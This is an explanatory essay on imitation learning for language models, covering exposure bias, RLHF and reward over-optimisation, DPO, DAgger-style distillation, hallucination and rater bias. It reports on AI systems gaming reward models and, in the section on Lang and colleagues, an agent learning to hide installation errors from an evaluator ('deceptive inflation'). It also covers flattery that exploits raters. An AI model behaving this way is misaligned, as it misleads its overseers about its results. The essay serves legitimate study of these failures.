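| Previous labels seen in training | Error when given the true previous label | Error when using its own |
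|---|---|---|
| Always true | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| 25% true at first, falling to none | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always its own | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The system with the lowest error on the teacher's data performed worst when running on its own, as happened with the driving networks that received their own recent path as input.

Bengio and colleagues compare scheduled sampling mainly with SEARN, an earlier algorithm for sequences of decisions. They cite the DAgger paper only by number, among "related ideas". Scheduled sampling lacks an essential part of DAgger, in which the teacher says what to do in the situation the learner has reached. With no teacher to ask, it still treats the next word of the original sentence as correct, even when the network has changed the words before it.

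Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, worked out where this leads. Suppose half of all captions are "red cup" and half are "blue sky". The training caption is "red cup", the network writes "blue", and training then teaches it to continue with "cup". Write $P$ for the distribution of real text and $Q$ for the network's. The part of the training objective that deals with the network's own first word $z$ is

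$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\; D\big(P(x_2)\,\big\|\,Q(x_2\mid x_1=z)\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This is smallest when the second word ignores the first. With $\epsilon$ at one half, the ideal network gets a quarter of its captions wrong ("red sky", "blue cup"), and as $\epsilon$ approaches zero it gets half of them wrong. More data cannot fix this. Huszár suspected that the method worked in practice partly because training stopped early. In the speech task, Bengio and colleagues had themselves noticed that the network trained only on its own labels effectively ignored them.

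Huszár also questioned teacher forcing's objective, which is to minimise $D(P\|Q)$. This penalises a network heavily for missing things that people write, but only lightly for writing things that nobody would. The reverse, $D(Q\|P)$, penalises unnatural text and would suit a text generator better. But computing it requires knowing how probable the network's sentences are in real text, which Huszár considered impractical in 2015.

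### Does exposure bias matter?

Language models are trained on human text but generate by continuing their own, a mismatch called *exposure bias*. Researchers proposed many fixes for it before anyone had measured how much harm it did. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either a passage from a real article or a passage it had written itself. If errors compound, the continuations of the model's own passages should be clearly worse, and the gap should grow as the passages get longer.

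The difference was about 1% on automatic measures, and it did not grow as the passage lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Human raters scored the quality of the continuations at 3.61 out of 5 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of a real passage, the model soon went back to writing fairly normal sentences, which they called self-recovery. They acknowledged that their test is only a proxy, since a model that ignored all previous words would pass it.

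Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion using tools from robotics. They showed that teacher forcing is behavioural cloning with a particular loss, credited Ross and Bagnell, and adopted their bound. If a model's average error per token on human text is $\varepsilon$, its total error over $T$ tokens of its own text lies between $T\varepsilon$, when errors do not compound, and $T^2\varepsilon$.

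They then measured the total for the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on texts of up to 512 tokens, using a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia in place of the human teacher. The total grew almost quadratically with length. The amount of error added by compounding depended on how the software picked each token. Always taking the most probable token led to 61% more error than the lower bound, and the model kept repeating one sentence about a naval blockade. Drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities reduced the excess to 39%, and slightly flattening those probabilities reduced it to 25%.

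*Perplexity*, the usual measure of a language model, is based on how well the model predicts the next token of human text. It correlated almost perfectly with the error per step (0.9997) but only weakly with the accumulated error per token in text the model generated (0.40).

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. He et al. sampled tokens at random and looked at short passages, where errors have little room to compound. Arora et al. found a real effect over longer texts, but they measured at most 70% extra error, while the worst case, fully quadratic growth, would multiply the error several hundred times over several hundred tokens. Their stand-in teacher may also be unreliable on the strange texts that matter most.

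### LeCun's formula

From 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a much stronger claim in his talks. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n .$$

If $e$ is 1%, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer is right 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time cannot be made reliable without a fundamental redesign.

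One reply is that the risk is not the same for every token. Many tokens are nearly certain given what precedes them, and elsewhere several wordings would do equally well. A more important objection is that the formula treats the first mistake as final, like a step off the mountain ridge in the theory of cloning. Suppose instead that a model which has gone wrong gets back on course with probability $r$ at each token. In this simple model, the share of time it spends off course levels off at

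$$\frac{e}{e+r},$$

which is 9% if $e$ is 1% and $r$ is 10%, however long the text. With $r=0$, LeCun's exponential returns. The self-recovery that He and colleagues observed suggests that $r$ is above zero for ordinary prose, and a model that checks its work can raise it further. But for an agent that can delete the wrong files or send an email to the wrong person, some mistakes really are final.

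### The three stages of InstructGPT

OpenAI built InstructGPT by combining cloning with training on the model's own answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text, and hired about 40 contractors to help train it to follow instructions.

| Stage | What people supplied | Who wrote the answers | Type of training |
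|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to about 13,000 prompts | Contractors | Behavioural cloning |
| 2. Reward model | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers to each of about 33,000 prompts | Mostly models from stage 1 | Supervised learning of preferences |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | Nothing new; about 31,000 prompts | The model being trained | On-policy, scored by the reward model |

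Ranking $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. The reward model $r$ learned from them with the same pairwise formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari games and simulated robots. Ouyang and colleagues name that work as the origin of their method. In stage 3, the model wrote an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and received

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

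where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from stage 1. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from that model, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Cloning alone produced part of this improvement, and stage 3 added more. In stage 3, the model was trained on its own text, and it was trained to produce what people preferred instead of what they had written. Because both changes were made at once, the results do not show why stage 3 helped.

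During stage 1, the model's error on held-out example answers began to rise after one pass through the data. Error on the teacher's data was again a poor guide to performance, since raters preferred models that had trained for longer. The team therefore made 16 passes and chose among the resulting models by their reward model scores.

### How far one can trust a reward model

In stage 3 the policy's answers move away from those that people ranked, so the reward model faces the same distribution shift as in the Pong games with endless volleys. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models.

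Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They could then optimise answers for a smaller model's score and check whether the gold score improved too.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the small model's score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

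$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

and for *best-of-n*, where the software generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces them. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty in InstructGPT.) The second formula, fitted to data with $n$ up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

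Gao and colleagues gave answer length as an example of what goes wrong. If longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers. They had seen this in other experiments. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the damage, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were nearly useless. A penalty like InstructGPT's had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

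More labels of the same kind help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the initial policy, the attainable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}} .$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by only 41%. The formula also shows when to stop, since letting $K$ grow much beyond $\log M$ adds risk without benefit. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. However, the proof assumes that someone picks the pairs without any information about which answers are good. Collecting new comparisons from a policy that has already improved breaks that assumption, so it offers a way past the ceiling.

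Gao and colleagues estimated what such fresh labels are worth. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Adding up $k$ rounds of length $d/k$ gives

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

For example, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the gold score in a single round peaks at $d = 2.7$ and falls back to zero at $d = 7.4$. Collecting new labels halfway lets the policy reach the same distance with a score of 5.1. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes each round starts afresh, and Gao and colleagues had not tested it.

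DAgger has the teacher label the situations the learner has most recently encountered for the same reason. Gao and colleagues credit the practice to earlier work on language models and do not cite DAgger. This looks like a rediscovery, although some of the people involved may well have known about DAgger.

### Direct preference optimisation and the return to fixed data

Reinforcement learning is expensive because the model has to write new answers throughout training. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford found a way to do without it, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). They started from the fact that the objective of InstructGPT's third stage has a known best solution:

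$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} .$$

One can turn this round and express the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, training can therefore adjust the policy directly to minimise

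$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is supervised learning on a fixed list of comparisons. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy writes nothing during training.

That simplicity reintroduces the weakness of cloning, because the comparisons don't cover the mistakes that the policy develops during training. Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

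*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) found that methods that kept generating new answers during training clearly beat those that used a fixed dataset. Limited variety and poor answers in the fixed data could not explain the gap on their own. Policies trained on fixed data were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but worse at writing good answers.

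This is puzzling, because the reward model is trained only on the same comparisons, and scoring more text from the policy adds no information about what people want. Gokul Swamy and colleagues offer an explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). Judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, so a limited number of comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that a simple judge would rate highly, whereas DPO has to search a much larger space. If they are right, reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO should shrink on tasks where writing an answer is as easy as judging it.

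Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that RLHF is itself a form of imitation, with the distribution behind the preference data as its model. The best solution $\pi^*$ makes a version of this idea easy to see. Apart from a constant, the average reward in InstructGPT's third stage equals

$$-\beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

so maximising it means imitating $\pi^*$. Nobody has ever demonstrated $\pi^*$, though. People's comparisons define it only indirectly, and it can be better than any answer the contractors wrote. RLHF also measures the mismatch on the model's own answers, whereas cloning measures it on the teacher's. Calling both of them imitation is therefore compatible with the evidence that on-policy data matter. Xiao and colleagues used the connection to derive a method that optimises the imitation objective directly, and it outperformed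 existing methods in their experiments.

### A teacher that grades every token

A reward model typically gives one score to a whole answer, which gives little information about where the answer went wrong. A DAgger teacher labels every step. No person could do this for millions of tokens, but a stronger language model can. Distillation trains a smaller *student* model to reproduce a larger *teacher* model. For a long time, the student usually learned from text the teacher had written, which is a form of behavioral cloning.

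In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher grades it. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced one version in 2023, at about the same time as another method called MiniLLM. At each point in the student's text, the teacher computes how probable it finds the token $a$ that the student chose. The grade is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s)} .$$

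When the student gives its token a probability of 50%, the grade is −3.9 if the teacher would have given it 1%, and +0.2 if the teacher would have given it 60%. On average these grades add up to minus the divergence $D(Q\|P)$ that Huszár wanted to minimise in 2015. Minimising it has become practical because the teacher, unlike real text, provides a probability for anything the student writes.

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a recipe for the method that other researchers now use as a baseline. Agarwal et al. and Thinking Machines both acknowledge DAgger as a forerunner, so in this case the idea did carry over from robotics.

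### Long tasks in 2026

Compounding errors matter more for agents that work on a task over many *turns*, each consisting of an action, such as opening a file, and its result. A mistake in turn 3 can make the next 30 turns pointless. Li, Qiang and colleagues went back to the original DAgger algorithm for this setting in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026).

They trained two small student models to fix bugs in real software, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. As in the original, the teacher labelled every turn but acted in only a random, shrinking share of them. In a second variant, based on AggreVaTe, the teacher took over partway through each task and finished it. The table gives the share of 466 test problems that each model solved.

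| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger method's lead over on-policy distillation is modest, about 17 or 18 problems, but it appears at both sizes. The comparison is less fair to reinforcement learning, which trained on only 293 tasks, while the DAgger method had 2,338 available.

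Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. On-policy distillation caught up slowly, because a weak student goes off course early in a long task and the teacher then ends up grading attempts that can no longer succeed. DAgger avoids this by letting the teacher take some of the turns. It also needs only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

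A language model is a more convenient DAgger teacher than a person in one important way, because it reads the same record of the task whether or not its own action will be carried out. The drone pilot and the students with the robot arm labelled badly because they could not feel the effect of their commands. But a model can still judge badly when the record is a long series of the student's mistakes. *TurnOPD* (2026) cites studies which found that token-by-token grades become unreliable on long runs, so it adjusts how many turns the student attempts and how much each turn counts in training. Another method it describes starts with short runs and gradually lengthens them.

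Other researchers do without a stronger teacher. In *self-distillation*, the same model is both teacher and student, but as the teacher it receives extra information, such as feedback that arrived after the attempt. *Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026) combines this with a search for the part of a long run where the agent's errors begin. Training then concentrates on the agent's original responses in that part, using hindsight to suggest better ones. The paper cites the DAgger paper for the mismatch between expert examples and the learner's own situations. The extra information makes the teacher more accurate, but the teacher can also end up recommending actions that the student cannot work out from the information it has.

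## When the model and its teacher know different things

Practising on its own text does not give a model its teacher's knowledge. In robotics, the correspondence problem came mainly from differences between the teacher's body and the robot's, which don't arise in text. But the teacher may still know more facts than the model, remember a conversation that the prompt leaves out, or do arithmetic that the model gets wrong. The model is then trained on what its teacher did without the reason for it, like the robot that couldn't hear the kettle.

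### Teaching a model to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 talk that this mismatch teaches language models to *hallucinate*, meaning to state plausible falsehoods with confidence. In his example, reported by the news site The Decoder, the fine-tuning data might give the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction. If that fact already appeared in the model's earlier training on general text (*pretraining*), the model learns to say what it knows. The data might also give *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If that film never appeared in pretraining, the model learns to name a film without knowing which one is right. Both answers are true, and the person writing them usually doesn't know which facts appeared in pretraining.

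Take a question with four answers that look equally plausible to the model. The teacher knows the right one and never says "I don't know". If $h$ stands for what she knows, the best possible clone gives each answer $a$ to the question $q$ the probability

$$P(a\mid q) = \sum_h P(a\mid q,h)\,P(h\mid q) = \tfrac14 .$$

Any probability the clone puts on "I don't know" makes the teacher's answers less likely, so training removes it. When it doesn't know the answer, the clone picks one of the four answers at random, states it as firmly as the teacher would, and is wrong three times in four. More examples of the same kind don't help with questions outside the training data.

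Leo Gao described this problem in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). A model trained to imitate a demonstrator seeks information as often as she did, regardless of how much it needs. If she uses a calculator for one sum in ten, so does the model, even if it is much worse at arithmetic. A model that knows more than the demonstrator will gather information and then ignore it, so that its decisions are as poor as hers. Gao considered the case where the model knows less more dangerous, because nothing warns the user that the model is guessing.

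Schulman's remedy combines two kinds of training. Cloning can teach a model to express doubt or question a premise, and reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so. In the example with four answers, let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost $c$ points and "I don't know" earn nothing. A guess is then worth

$$\tfrac14 - \tfrac34 c$$

on average, so it pays to admit ignorance once $c$ exceeds one third. If wrong answers cost nothing, reinforcement learning encourages guessing as well.

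Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument but limited it to questions a model has to answer from memory, because a model summarising a supplied text has the same information as the writer. Readers raised two objections in the comments. One reader pointed out that InstructGPT's fine-tuned models had made up less than the versions that also went through reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence against Goldberg, because the figures came from tasks where the answer should be based on a supplied text. The other objection is harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so the model may simply learn the new fact.

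### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions. To find out what the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using different prompts and some random sampling. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested each copy on other facts.

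The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to state known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had memorised everything. The table gives the percentage of test questions that models trained on a single kind of fact answered correctly.

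| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Best-known facts, stopped early | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known: right with every prompt | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Right with some prompts | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in some random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

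Memorising unknown facts made the model fail on nearly half of the questions it had originally answered most reliably. Across the mixtures, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the model memorised more unknown facts. Accuracy also fell on other types of question, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming company founders.

This fits Schulman's prediction but doesn't establish his mechanism. These models answered every question, so the experiment could measure lost knowledge but not a growing willingness to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that suggests another explanation: after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the words from those answers, even in irrelevant contexts. The paper also describes a study that supports Schulman more directly, in which fine-tuned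 models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in their training examples.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". Trained on a mixture of half known and half unknown facts, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Whether the reduction in wrong answers justifies the loss of right ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The study used one model and short answers, and deciding what a model knows is harder when an answer runs to several paragraphs.

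### Guessing before any demonstration

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to pretraining, before anyone has written an example answer. A model that writes only true statements could also judge whether a statement is true, since it would give false ones a low probability. If no judge can separate true from false statements on some topic, no well-trained model can avoid errors when writing about it. The paper proves that, up to correction terms, a model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when judging an even mix of true and false statements.

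Birthdays are such a topic, because nothing about a person reveals the date. For arbitrary facts like these, the bound becomes

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \delta - \text{small terms}.$$

The *singleton rate* is the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. It comes from an estimate by Alan Turing, based on the idea that if many species in a sample appear only once, many more probably remain unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in real text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but its $\delta$ is large because it matches real text poorly.

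This account is more compatible with Schulman's than it first appears. Pretraining trains the model to imitate writers who knew things it doesn't, such as the birthday in an obituary, so the same gap between the model's knowledge and a writer's already arises there. *Innovation* (2026) points out a weakness in an older version of the theory, which defines a fact as anything the source of the training text could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version instead assumes that the training text contains only valid statements.

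Kalai and colleagues disagree with Schulman more clearly about why later training has not solved the problem. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In terms of the points above, $c$ is zero, so a developer who trains for a high score trains the model to guess. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With a threshold of one quarter, the penalty is the one third worked out earlier. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models.

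### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A wrong guess can also mislead the model about what comes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that isn't told where the prize is, and is trained on recordings of the expert, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model acts, it opens a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, even if the box holds the frog.

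The prediction was correct for the recordings, because the expert's choice revealed where the prize was. The model's own choice reveals nothing. Let $\theta$ be the hidden information, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens next. Someone watching the expert should update like this:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

A learner that chose $a$ itself has to leave out the middle factor, $P(a\mid\theta)$. Statisticians call this treating the action as an *intervention*.

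The error can compound over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambler with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a learner plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut machine 3's odds of being the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But a learner that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because an expert picks the best machine six times as often as any other, so the odds double despite the loss. In three runs of 20 plays each, this learner settled on the best machine once and on a bad one twice. When the learner no longer treated its own choices as evidence, it was playing mostly the best machine by the end of all three runs.

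In a language model, the hidden information is whatever the writer of the training text knew, and the actions are words. Once a model has written a made-up date, it continues as if someone who knew the date had written it. The effect is larger when the prompt contains less of what the writer knew.

The same thing can happen to a robot. A teacher may have seen which of two closed tins holds the tea, while the robot's camera did not record this. In every recording the opened tin contains tea, so the clone learns to open either tin and start spooning. The planner in the Super Mario experiment had this kind of advantage over its learner. Some roboticists removed the advantage by making teleoperators work from the robot's own camera feed.

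Ortega and colleagues propose having the expert label the learner's own attempts, much as in DAgger, though for a different purpose. Hidden information biases a clone no matter how capable it is or how many recordings it has, so the clone needs these labels even where plain cloning would otherwise be enough. The expert must be available during training. They left open how to get the same result from recordings alone, which would require assumptions about what the expert knew.

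### Copying a stronger chatbot

Models can also learn from better-informed models. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did the same using ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the model did not match ChatGPT on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions.

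| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Wide range of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The broad copies had learned its style. The share of their answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and they used lists where ChatGPT did. One explained a machine learning algorithm in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an introduction and a list of differences, but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge often missed such errors. Imitating ChatGPT did make the copies' text less toxic.

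The drop from 17 to 10 seems to confirm Schulman's prediction that copying a larger model would increase hallucination. Gudibande and colleagues instead attribute it to a mismatch between chatty training data and terse test questions, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The result also doesn't show that copying transfers only style, since training on the right kind of question closed much of the gap, and plain fine-tuning on a larger model's runs greatly improved Li and colleagues' small coding models. Copying seems to work best when the examples concentrate on one kind of task and the student already has most of the knowledge it needs.

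On-policy distillation doesn't remove the mismatch either. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* favours it when the expert's feedback is noisy, but a teacher with extra knowledge is a different problem. Suppose that, for the earlier question with four plausible answers, the teacher model assigns a probability of 96% to the right answer and 1% each to the three wrong ones and "I don't know". The average log-probability it assigns to a random guess is $-3.5$, and to "I don't know" $-4.6$. A student that can't tell the answers apart therefore scores better on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know", because the teacher's probabilities reflect knowledge the student lacks.

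### Evaluators who see less than the model

So far, the teacher has known more than the model. But as models take on longer tasks, the people who judge their work often see only part of it. Schulman said in his talk that raters may lack the information to check a claim, and that they reward what sounds right. The people judging the simulated hand had a similar problem, because they couldn't see that it only seemed to grasp the object.

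Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences for RLHF. They assume that the evaluator follows the noisy-rationality model but judges what she believes happened. With $G$ for the true value of a run, and $o$ and $o'$ for what she sees of two runs, she prefers the first with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(\mathbb{E}[G\mid o] - \mathbb{E}[G\mid o'])\big),$$

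where the averages use her own beliefs. Ordinary RLHF treats her answers as judgements of the runs themselves, so it trains the policy to look good to her.

In their main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error $-5$, a hidden failure $-6$ and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. A success prints a message whether or not errors are suppressed. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried.

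| What the agent does | True average value | Average value in the evaluator's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, leaving errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs, hiding errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, unless the evaluator thinks that more than five in six silent logs conceal a failure. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour *deceptive inflation*. The term covers any behaviour that earns a higher score by making the evaluator overestimate the results, whether or not the agent intends to deceive her. Too much suspicion causes a different fault, *overjustification*. If the evaluator takes silence as a sign that the agent did nothing, the agent learns to prove that it did the work by printing long logs that she would rather not read.

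They prove that RLHF's best policy must show at least one of these two faults if the same events always produce the same log, and if that policy and the truly best policy are each suboptimal by the other's standard. The result extends to DPO, because leaving out the reward model doesn't change what the evaluator saw. Their proof and examples concern very simple worlds, but they cite two 2024 studies that observed deceptive behaviour in language models trained on feedback from evaluators who had a partial view or too little time.

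### Remedies, and what they owe to robotics

The most direct remedy is to fit the demonstrations to what the learner knows. Gekhman and colleagues recommend removing unknown facts or relabelling them, and they report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models matched their fine-tuning examples to knowledge from pretraining. The camera feed served the same purpose for robots, but Gekhman and colleagues trace the idea to Schulman, Gao and Goldberg, and cite no robotics work on teachers who know more than the learner. Kalai and colleagues took their scoring rule from school examinations that deduct points for wrong answers. Schulman also suggested letting a model look facts up, which narrows the gap between what it knows and what its teacher knows.

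Lang and colleagues tried building the evaluator's beliefs into the reward model when the evaluator had only a partial view. With a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly, this led to the best policy in three of four small test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth case, the evaluator's answers fitted several different sets of goals, and no amount of feedback could have distinguished them. Real evaluators' beliefs are much harder to write down and vary from person to person.

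This work has roots in robotics. Lang's co-authors include Russell and Anca Dragan, and the paper treats RLHF as a relative of inverse reinforcement learning and of the two-player game in which only the human knows the goal. Unlike that game, the paper's setting also gives the machine information that the human lacks. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing quick judgements with a few slower ones based on everything that happened, or letting the evaluator question the model about what she couldn't see. Such questioning reverses the arrangement in robotics, where robots queried their teachers. The evaluator would need a way to tell whether the model's answers were true, which Lang and colleagues described as an unsolved problem.

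## Raters who make systematic mistakes

In Lang and colleagues' example, the evaluator misjudged the agent because the log did not show its failures. People also misjudge answers they can read in full, because many prefer a confident tone, longer text or replies that agree with them. When most raters share a bias, collecting more ratings does not average it out.

Roboticists had studied teachers' mistakes since the 1990s, and most of the five sources of error that Kaiser and colleagues identified are not random noise. Preference training instead took its account of human error from inverse reinforcement learning, where the noisy-rationality model uses a single number, $\beta$, to represent every kind of error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as still the most widely used model of human feedback. Drawing largely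 on psychology and research into recommender systems, the survey also discusses fatigue, the wording and order of questions, and the influence of other people's opinions, none of which has a term in the standard formula.

### A bias that more data confirms

Suppose raters compare two answers, A and B, to the same question. B is truly better by 0.5 on the reward model's scale, but A flatters the reader, and raters unknowingly credit it with one extra point. To them, A looks better by 0.5. If they otherwise follow the noisy-rationality model with $\beta = 1$, they choose A with probability

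$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-0.5)}} \approx 0.62 .$$

A reward model trained on the assumption that rating errors are random will treat the 62% preference for A as evidence that A is better by 0.5, when B is actually better by that amount. The chance that most raters pick B is about one in five with 11 ratings and below 1% with 101, so collecting more ratings mainly reduces the chance of getting the right order by luck.

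Allowing for more random error does not help, because a different $\beta$ changes the size of the gap but cannot reverse it. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random even widens the gap slightly, from 0.5 to 0.56, because some of the votes for B then count as random errors.

Flattery can appear in an answer to almost any question, so the reward model may learn to add a point for it in any context. Reinforcement learning then favours a flattering answer over any plain one that is better by less than a point.

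### Modelling the mistakes people make

If random error is the wrong assumption, researchers can try to replace it with a better one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could stop. A program that allows only for random lapses can predict her behaviour well and still infer that she wants to smoke.

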